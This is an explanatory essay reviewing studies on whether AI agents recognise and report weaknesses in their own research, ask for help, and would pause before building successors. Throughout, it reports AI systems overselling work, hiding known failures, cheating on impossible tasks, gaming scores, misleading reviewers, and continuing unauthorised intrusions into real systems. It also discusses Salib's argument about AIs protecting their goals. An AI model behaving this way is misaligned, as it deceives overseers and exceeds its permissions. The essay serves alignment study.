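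One question was about how well developers can control personas, the characters that a language model can take on. This is fairly close to alignment research. The other was about how to detect when a model designed to analyse tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but made little progress on either question. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agent working on the detector gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and had hedged so much that it was hard to tell what it had found.

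The agents' own reviewers had already raised much of this. Each agent could send its draft to another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. None of these reviews recommended acceptance. The last review of the detector paper objected that six failed statistics didn't rule out a better one, which was also Nguyen's main criticism. The last review of the personas paper described the traits as hand-picked. When the agents first submitted their drafts, they reported that their own review was a "weak reject" and listed what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them another day.

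The researchers found no significant attempts to make the results look better than they were, although 7 of 11 of the team's collaborators had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick its results. The agents began with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. On five occasions a subordinate agent made up or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it every time.

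But the agents made poor use of what they knew. They responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started over, though both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The reviews mixed the most damaging objections with many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also cited a lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. A well-motivated AI evaluating its successor could fail in the same way, by listing a serious doubt about its tests among many minor limitations and still recommending release.

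The study's design may have contributed to this. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had failed to answer the question, even if they recognized the failure.

The agents' reviews were also milder than the experts', and Kirgis and colleagues think harsher reviews might have led the agents to change course. It is unclear whether the agents could tell good work from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

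*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) covers only two AI-written papers, which is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, and they released the expert reviews to make it easier for others to check their interpretation. They also released the detailed logs for the personas question, but not for the detector question, because the original detector paper wasn't public yet.

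Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed in much the same ways, but it reported a negative result rather than inventing a positive one. In Epoch AI's test, the same model left its reruns out of its write-up, possibly because Epoch AI had given it a score to beat. There are far too few runs to establish this, but developers who want honest reports may need to be careful about also asking for a high score.

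### Overselling in everyday use

Ryan Greenblatt found a similar problem in ordinary work with AIs. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) reports that models often oversell their work, leave out problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Greenblatt had almost never seen a model volunteer that it might have done something badly.

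In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

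Another model built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions included the answer to one of the steps. When asked to show some of the data, the model presented a neat sample without comment, but it immediately pointed out the mistake when asked if there were any issues.

An agent that oversells its work can also weaken a review, even if it asked for the review in good faith. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes gave their AI reviewers instructions that led to much softer reviews, and that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. In the successor example, asking for a review is worth 2.1 if the successor has a 90% chance of being good and the reviewer stops 60% of bad successors. If a glowing report led the reviewer to stop only 20% of them, asking would be worth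 −1.9, which is worse than building without a review (−1).

This account rests mainly on one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on unusually hard tasks that ran for a long time without supervision. Greenblatt expects the problems to be much rarer in typical software work, where a person is closely involved. Some users told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less. Many people, especially at AI companies, disagree with the account and think current models do try to do what they are supposed to. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on nearly everything it could measure. Greenblatt suspects that such measurements miss the hardest tasks, and that companies get better at passing their own tests faster than they fix the underlying problem.

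Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought that similar ones would very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. Later results fit this so far. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 also wrote the misleading research report in Epoch AI's test. Honest reporting on coding apparently didn't carry over to research, though one research project is weak evidence.

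### Tasks with no honest solution

To test whether a model will admit failure, researchers can give it a task that it can't complete honestly. The model should say so, and if it appears to succeed, it must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates of cheating.

| Impossible task | Told not to cheat? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
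|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction nearly halved Mythos Preview's cheating on the coding problems. To obey it, the model had to recognize that what it would otherwise have done was cheating. So in many of these cases it could probably have told people that the task was impossible, but did so only after a warning. The remaining 20% are harder to interpret, because the model may have thought its solution was legitimate or may have ignored the instruction.

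Newer models cheat too. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's measured ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports quick experiments with tasks that offer a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, while the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. Fable 5.2's explanations sounded so honest that peralice first suspected even the 10% might be grading errors, but then found that some numbers in its code differed from those it claimed to have used. On one task, adding a line that said the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%,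 but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings very tentative.

### Not knowing and not saying

An AI that overstates its results may not know that they are weak, which is a failure of meta-competence, or it may know and not say so, which is a failure of honesty or motivation. Someone who reads only the report can't tell which failure occurred, because the report is equally confident in both cases.

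If an AI knows about a flaw in its work, people may learn of it by asking the right question or by rewarding candour. Neither will get an accurate answer from an AI that is unaware of the flaw, which needs better judgement or an outside check.

In some cases, the AI clearly knew of a problem and didn't report it. Fable 5 called its reruns fishing while it was doing them. Greenblatt had a model run a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors, but the model reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt later asked, it knew that the script had failed. Greenblatt attributes such behaviour mostly to a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training, rather than to scheming. An AI might sincerely want its successor to be safe and still have a habit of presenting its work as finished.

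In other cases, it is less clear whether the model already knew about a flaw that it spots as soon as someone asks, because it may have looked only when asked. Greenblatt doubts that Opus 4.5 understands itself well enough for its explanations of its own behaviour to be much more informative than another AI's reading of the same transcript. Asking about flaws can also lead a model to assume that a flaw exists. One model, asked to review something for issues, repeatedly asked Greenblatt where the issue was, although there wasn't one. An admission is good evidence that a model knew of a flaw only if the model doesn't make similar admissions about sound work.

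An AI can also be unaware of a weakness because it didn't check its work, and it can then truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Greenblatt found that models were reluctant to test a whole system from start to finish and more willing to write small tests they could be confident of passing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples of the model falling short of a human researcher. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, several of these involve skipping checks that would have taken little effort.

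To tell whether an AI missed a weakness in its work or knew about it and didn't report it, researchers would need three measurements for each piece of work. The first is the AI's private estimate of the chance that its result is right. They could ask for it in a separate session, make clear that only accuracy counts, and compare it with what the AI wrote in its reasoning while working. The second is the estimate a careful reader would make from the AI's report alone. The third is the outcome, such as whether the result holds up when experts repeat the work. Suppose four agents each produce many results, of which 30% hold up.

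| Agent | Average private estimate | Readers' average estimate | Results that hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Knows but doesn't say | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Partly knows and overstates | 55% | 80% | 30% |
| Knows and says | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The total overstatement is the sum of two gaps:

readers' estimate − outcome = (readers' estimate − private estimate) + (private estimate − outcome).

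For the agent that partly knows, readers are 50 points too optimistic. Of these, 25 points come from what the agent leaves out and 25 from its own misjudgement. These averages measure only calibration, so researchers would also need to check discrimination, meaning whether the agent privately gave lower estimates to the results that failed.

The private estimate is the hardest of these to trust. A model that suspects it is being tested may answer differently than it would in ordinary work, just as Fable 5.2 behaved differently when it learned that someone was measuring its behaviour. Researchers could hide the purpose of the question or use tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unexpressed doubts, but these tools are fallible too.

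On a hard-to-supervise task, researchers may never learn the outcome, but they can compare the AI's private estimate with its report. This can show them whether an AI hides its doubts about a successor, even if nobody can tell whether the successor is safe. An AI that reports its estimate honestly could still be wrong.

### Alignment work that AIs do well

An AI that reported its weaknesses accurately would sometimes report none worth mentioning, because AI agents already do better than people on some alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment on how a weak AI model can teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AIs more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant no improvement, and 1 meant the stronger model reached its full potential. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, human researchers reached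 0.23 after seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days. But the agents worked on very small models, and their best method had no effect on the model Anthropic sells. They also repeatedly tried to game the test.

The August study by Chen and colleagues, on ten well-measured failures, gives stronger evidence. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results on a forum and a leaderboard, and a separate program scored each method. Chen and colleagues report that the share of the gap to a perfect score closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people measure success. The agents closed 39% of the gap for another of the failures, answering confidently instead of signalling uncertainty.

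The 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was unequal. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best of many favours lucky attempts. In a further test, 30 runs that began with a human idea and 30 that began with whatever the agents chose ended up with similar scores.

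Chen and colleagues made it difficult for an agent to misreport its work. Before each training run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper matched the code. A final review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, as the models did in Epoch AI's test. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight of the 39, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one of the cheating methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods that the researchers reported as best.

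They also tried something very close to an AI aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

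An AI with accurate self-knowledge would therefore not defer on every alignment task. If it wanted to reduce sycophancy on a trusted benchmark, asking an experienced researcher which method to try first would take up their time and probably wouldn't improve the result. It would have much more reason to ask whether the benchmarks covered the faults that matter. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Sonnet 5 could know that, on the audit, it had nearly matched Anthropic's own training, and still not know how its version of Opus 4.8 would behave elsewhere.

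None of these studies compared an AI's forecasts of how good its alignment research would be with how good it turned out to be. The personas paper comes closest, because it has both the agent's own reviews and an expert's grade, but it is only one paper. Chen and colleagues' set-up could provide a proper measurement if each agent also wrote down, before training, the score it expected. A study of the same size would then produce about 1,600 forecasts, which researchers could use to see whether the agents knew which of their methods would fail, at least for alignment work that someone already knows how to score.

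## Do AI agents ask for help when they need it?

An agent can still change course if it stops to ask for help midway through a task, rather than admitting a weakness in its final report after the work is done. To test whether agents do this, researchers leave something out of a task, or make it unclear what the agent is allowed to do, and see whether it asks before continuing.

### Tasks with missing information

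For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a quick stop is. Other tasks are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", or contain two contradictory instructions. The agent can question a simulated human at any time, who answers questions about these gaps and replies "irrelevant question" to any others.

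The researchers chose gaps that agents couldn't fill by searching or guessing. When they checked the tasks by running models without the simulated human, the models solved at most 5% of them. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, and about 11% when it could only read the tasks.

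Four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for missing information.

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, but then its user might as well do the work. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on two things: precision, the share of questions that hit a gap, and recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about. They combine the two into a score called ASK-F1:

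ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that asks fifty questions and finds four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks just one question, about a real gap, has 100% precision but 20% recall, so it scores 33%.

| Model | Precision | Recall | ASK-F1 | Tasks solved |
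|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 (added later) | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |

The fall in tasks solved makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. If it asked about 80% of gaps and each task had four, it would fill all four only 41% of the time, assuming it missed gaps independently. Still, the original four models missed at least half the gaps. One missed question may also be enough to cause failure when an AI builds a successor, since it could ask good questions about nine doubtful choices and cause a disaster by not asking about the tenth.

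Claude and Gemini asked about roughly 60% of the gaps in database tasks but only about 35% in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know a lot about general engineering practice, so they fill gaps with whatever programmers usually do. An AI that has read thousands of alignment papers will also know a usual method for almost everything, whether or not that method suits the successor it is building.

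Some agents noticed that something was wrong and submitted their work anyway. The researchers examined 20 failures on database tasks in which Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 9 of them, the model had clear evidence that its answer was wrong, and sometimes it had reasoned that the task was impossible. It had nobody to ask in those runs. In another 20 such failures, it could have asked the simulated human, but it still knowingly submitted a bad answer in 8. The samples are small, but they show that an agent can fail to ask for help even when it doubts its answer and has someone to ask.

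Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scores about 65 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores about 80. Both scores are well above the paper's best results for both ASK-F1 and tasks solved.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model had higher precision and recall on 30 new tasks of that kind and solved more of them.

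A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software, and one trained only on software tasks asked better questions about databases, though the gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning tricks that work in only one field.

That may be right, but part of the gain could come from the model simply learning to expect gaps, since every task in both fields had at least three. Under this reward, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap, even without the bonus. The model can't have learned only to ask more, because its precision rose too. But the experiment doesn't show whether it would refrain from asking questions when a task has no gaps.

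The training also depended on people who knew exactly what was missing because they had removed it. But nobody could list the faults that an AI overlooks in its successor.

### When is a question worth asking?

Even a careful agent shouldn't ask about everything, because people have limited time and the agent can often find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this choice for agents that rely on the same busy person. An agent that lacks a fact can search the records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. In one example, the first search has a 30% chance of success, but after four failures the next has only about a 4% chance.

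For an agent with nothing else to do, the best policy has two thresholds, the number of failed searches after which it should ask for help and the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. In the example, a waiting agent should stop searching after five failures. When it should ask depends on how much the question disrupts the person. If the disruption is slight, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. If the disruption is extreme, it should ask only after six failures, and stop searching when it asks.

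An agent that has other work should often ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it is busy. In another example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given one extra task, but asking early is still the better policy. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask. With several agents, which question is best to answer first can change when another question joins the queue. A company with thousands of research agents would face this problem constantly, and an agent's vague worry about a successor's tests could easily wait behind many urgent questions about software.

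Wang and colleagues assume that the agent already knows what it is missing and that the person answers correctly. In their model, a search that finds nothing gives the agent more reason to ask. But when an AI is looking for faults in its successor, every search that finds nothing gives it less reason to ask.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers an agent that may lack the ability to do a task, rather than a fact. A small model starts the task and can hand it to a stronger model partway through. Meanwhile, the system keeps updating an estimate of the small model's chance of success. When the small model has finished its answer, the system should hand the task over if

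chance of success < *q* − *γ*/*L*,

where *q* is the chance that the stronger model gets it right, *γ* is the cost of handing over, and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and handing over costs 15% as much as an error, the small model should keep only tasks on which its chance is above 75%. With a helper who is right 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 45%. Earlier in the task, the system must also weigh the effort it would save by stopping now against what it could learn by letting the small model go on a little longer.

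The rule works only if the estimate is accurate. In a simulation, Shaikh made some failing attempts look just like successful ones. As the share of failures disguised this way rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The share of tasks the small model handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, although it should have risen as the model's errors became harder to see.

Shaikh then tried the idea on 257 short programming tasks, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a stronger one with 7 billion. The system handed 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average less than a third of the way through. This raised the success rate from 62% to 75% without increasing the total text the two models generated, though the larger model needs more computing power for each word. The test was narrow, with one pair of old, small models, one run and a fixed threshold for handing over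 instead of the best changing one. Also, a separate statistical predictor triggered the handovers, rather than the small model asking for help. The predictor was fitted to tasks with known results and based on the small model's uncertainty about each word.

### Judging a case and acting in it

Developers could ask an AI when it would seek help, but the answer may not predict what it actually does. *DelegationBench*, by Pochampally (2026), tests this with 156 short scenarios about everyday tasks such as managing files, sending messages and making purchases. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash is reasonable, but permanently deleting it is more doubtful. For each proposed action, a model can go ahead, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios,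 and Pochampally compared the majority label for each with the choices of ten models.

Researchers often score models by how often they agree with such labels. Pochampally found three ways in which this can mislead.

A model can agree with people without responding to the features of a scenario that matter. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that chooses a response by searching for certain words and phrases. It agreed with the students 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature, such as whether the action can be undone, and the rule's choice changed in only 9 of them (19%). The models responded to the change in 46–71% of the pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, but raising the stakes didn't change how often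 it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

The wording of the question also affects whether a model chooses to act. Pochampally put the same decisions to the models in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied across formats by 52.5 percentage points for the least consistent model and by 4.2 points for the most consistent, Claude Opus 4.8.

The third problem matters most for deference. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, one of which let them ask the user a question. Every model asked less often when carrying out the tasks than it had chosen to when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share fell from 40% to 6.7%.

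The experiment doesn't identify the cause of the drop, because several things changed at once. When judging a case, a model saw a proposed action and a list of responses that included asking. When doing the task, it had to work out an action for itself, and the instructions didn't mention permission. Some of the drop could be harmless, since an agent that chooses its own action can pick a milder one that needs no permission. But the models used the tool from the original proposal in 60–84% of the tasks, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The models' judgments did partly predict their behavior, since each model was more likely to use that tool in scenarios where it had more often judged that it should act.

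Suppose developers ask an AI whether it would get a review before continuing to train a successor that had an odd test result. The AI sincerely says yes. But the developers have already pointed out the moment of decision and mentioned review as an option. During a week of actual training runs, the AI decides what to do next thousands of times, and nothing marks the step that takes the successor past the point where a review would help.

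The contract experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because it made the models decide about each contract. Developers could test whether an AI would ask for help unprompted by giving it a realistic version of the whole job and planting a problem partway through.

### Ignoring reasons to stop

In several real incidents, AI agents kept going despite strong evidence that they should stop. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

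Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the systems it reached as part of a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized that such evidence came from real systems in about 1% of its actions. In 72%, it had explained the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it hadn't considered the question. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while nobody had asked the working model, as is usual for an agent at work.

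Anthropic also replayed the incident, pausing at different points to ask the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. Later the figure fell to almost zero, even though the evidence had become stronger. The model seems to have become certain only after committing to its plan.

In another incident, an unreleased research model attacked systems it took to be copies of real ones. Anthropic replayed this incident too and asked the model whether it would continue if it were certain its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it wouldn't. In 210 of those 225, it then continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

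Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic reran key moments, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the runs. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it didn't.

Reminders helped, but their effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message telling it to stay within its task, but only 40% of the time when that message came three turns earlier. An AI that starts a long training run intending to ask for review could forget to ask in the same way.

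Some models were willing to stop if they could. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without a penalty, the model ended the task in every rerun soon after its original target had disappeared. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up during its incident, but the command didn't work. By the time the command had failed eight times, the model had broken into systems that belonged to someone else. Developers who want an AI to defer need to check that it has a working way to do so.

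These tasks were unusual in that people had told the models to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

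A fresh copy of the model might catch this kind of error. Copies tend to share a model's blind spots, but Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence well when it wasn't in the middle of a task. If an AI has spent days on a successor and then sees a strange test result, a copy with no knowledge of that work may take the result more seriously.

### Missing facts and missing ability

Most of these tests involve a missing fact or permission, whereas an AI that is bad at alignment lacks an ability. An agent can often tell that it is missing a fact because it gets stuck, as when it needs a number to finish a database query and doesn't have one. An AI that lacks skill may never get stuck, because it can carry out every step even if it does some of them badly.

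A person can supply a fact or give permission in one sentence. In Pochampally's study, agents simply asked for permission 120 times, and in 117 of those cases they went ahead after a plain yes. If an AI asks whether it may release its successor and someone says yes, the AI has permission but is no better at alignment. To help, the person would have to examine the work and find what the AI missed.

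The small model in Shaikh's experiment did lack ability, but the predictor that detected this had been trained on tasks with known results. The stronger model solved 81% of all the tasks but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model had failed, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Likewise, an AI that finds alignment hard will often be asking people who also find it hard.

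An AI unsure of its alignment skill may only be able to ask a broad question, such as "I can't find anything wrong, but I don't trust my methods. Could someone check the whole approach?" On HiL-Bench, that question would lower its score, because the simulated human treats broad questions as irrelevant. A model trained on the score might learn to ask about every missing number without raising its general doubts.

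## Would an AI slow down or decline to build its successor?

An AI that doubts its alignment skill and can't find anyone able to check its work can still wait or decline to build the successor. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects capable AIs to do this even if nobody trains them to be cautious. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI able to improve itself has the same reasons as people to fear a stronger AI.

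In the usual story of AI catastrophe, an AI improves itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal, and each improved version does the same until nobody can control the result. Salib accepts the story's premises that a capable AI could have almost any goal, that most goals give it a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and that alignment is hard. But these premises also apply when the builder is an AI. The AI that Salib has in mind holds back to protect its own goals, whether or not it cares about people.

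### An AI with something to lose

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips is considering building a more capable AI. If it gives the new AI a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will compete and the new one will win. Copying its own objective into the new AI would also create a stronger rival if that objective rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself.

The two AIs could share a single objective, so that both get credit for the same paper clips. Salib argues that this may still fail, because an AI can come to care about something that was only correlated with reward during training. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might have learned to care about bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same rewards, might discover that casting works better and come to care about casting. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would lose what it cares about. Salib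 compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, though few people would give up the goal of not starving in exchange for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20% more fertile.

The first AI can't copy its real goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet read. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as it is for people. Milder kinds of improvement have problems too. An AI could make millions of exact copies of itself, but they would be rivals if each copy's goal was about that copy. It could run on faster hardware, but to get it, the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

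Part of this argument doesn't apply to a well-motivated AI, which wouldn't mind being replaced by a better system. Salib grants that even a selfish AI might accept replacement by a system that fully shared its priorities. But if aligning a successor is as hard as Salib thinks, an AI that cares about people has good reason to fear aligning it badly.

### The order in which abilities arrive

According to Salib, whether an AI pauses depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk that a stronger system could have conflicting goals, and aligning the improved system with its own goals.

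| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself until it sees the danger, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without ever pausing | High |
| Risk, self-improvement, alignment | Holds back from the start until it solves alignment | Low |
| Risk, alignment, self-improvement | Holds back from the start until it has learned both other skills | Low |
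| Alignment, risk, self-improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because AIs should usually master easier problems before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it also has to do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. Alignment should be harder still. There seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI that isn't aligned than one that is, so an AI looking for a way to build an aligned one would probably find a way to build an unaligned one first. Human abilities follow the same order. Most people understand the risk well enough to follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, a small number can advance AI, and nobody has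 solved alignment. GPT-4 could already explain the risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another.

Salib worries less about the other orders than the ratings suggest, because most of them are likely only in a world that is safer for other reasons. For example, AIs would tend to solve alignment before they could improve themselves only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would presumably solve alignment soon too.

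This leads to the prediction that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, at least if the AIs have any say. People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first, though they could waste that chance by pushing AI past human level themselves.

The ratings assume that the AI's goals conflict with people's. Salib considers it dangerous for an AI to learn alignment early because it would align its successors with itself. If the AI has good motives, that is the best outcome. The danger with such an AI is greatest when it can improve itself but can't yet align the result. Salib finds this order both likely and safe, but the outcome depends on whether the AI really pauses.

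Salib knew of only one earlier academic paper that formally examined whether an AI would want to improve itself, Joshua Gans's unpublished *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. Gans used economic models with two strong assumptions: an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialized in gaining power, and it couldn't solve the alignment problem, so it couldn't make those AIs obey it. Salib considers both assumptions highly debatable and does without them. If the second assumption is dropped, an AI might be able to solve alignment, but it would also have to judge whether it had succeeded.

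### Believing that alignment is solved

In Salib's account, the pause ends when the AI solves alignment. In practice, it would end when the AI *believed* it had solved alignment, which could be much earlier. An AI could know that misaligned successors are dangerous and still wrongly think its own alignment method works.

Suppose the AI pauses and checks one alignment method after another until one passes, and 5% of the methods work. Its check passes 90% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 methods, it would pass 45 good ones and 190 bad ones, so the first method to pass has an 81% chance of being bad. On average, the AI would end its pause after about four methods, though it would need to try about twenty to find one that works.

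If the AI knew how lax its check was, it would keep waiting. But if it thought that only 0.2% of bad methods could pass, it would think its method had a 96% chance of working. In the earlier example, that is enough for it to build its successor alone. The AI understands the risk equally well in both cases, and the only difference is what it believes about its own check.

So Salib's list needs a fourth ability, meta-competence. Evidence from people and from coding suggests that it tends to come with the skill itself, so an AI that can't yet align its successor often won't know that it can't. Rather than pause for long, the AI will probably see the danger, learn to improve itself, work on alignment for a while, mistakenly decide that it has succeeded, and build its successor.

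Understanding the risk has not made people pause. Salib notes that the heads of all three major AI labs signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept building more capable AIs. Salib suggests that an arms race may be one reason, since each company expects its competitors to continue if it stops. Each company could also continue because it is confident that it will be careful enough, and an AI could easily share that confidence.

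### Do current models protect their goals?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. If models like this feared their successors, they might refuse the work or sandbag, meaning deliberately do worse than they could. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found no cases of sandbagging. A call for a pause came from Anthropic rather than its models, as Nolan (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

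This doesn't refute Salib. Anthropic still judges Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers, so the model may not be able to improve itself without people. People also decide whether to build the next system, so AIs have had little say. But models have been able to explain the danger for years, and being able to explain it doesn't seem to have made them reluctant to work on AI.

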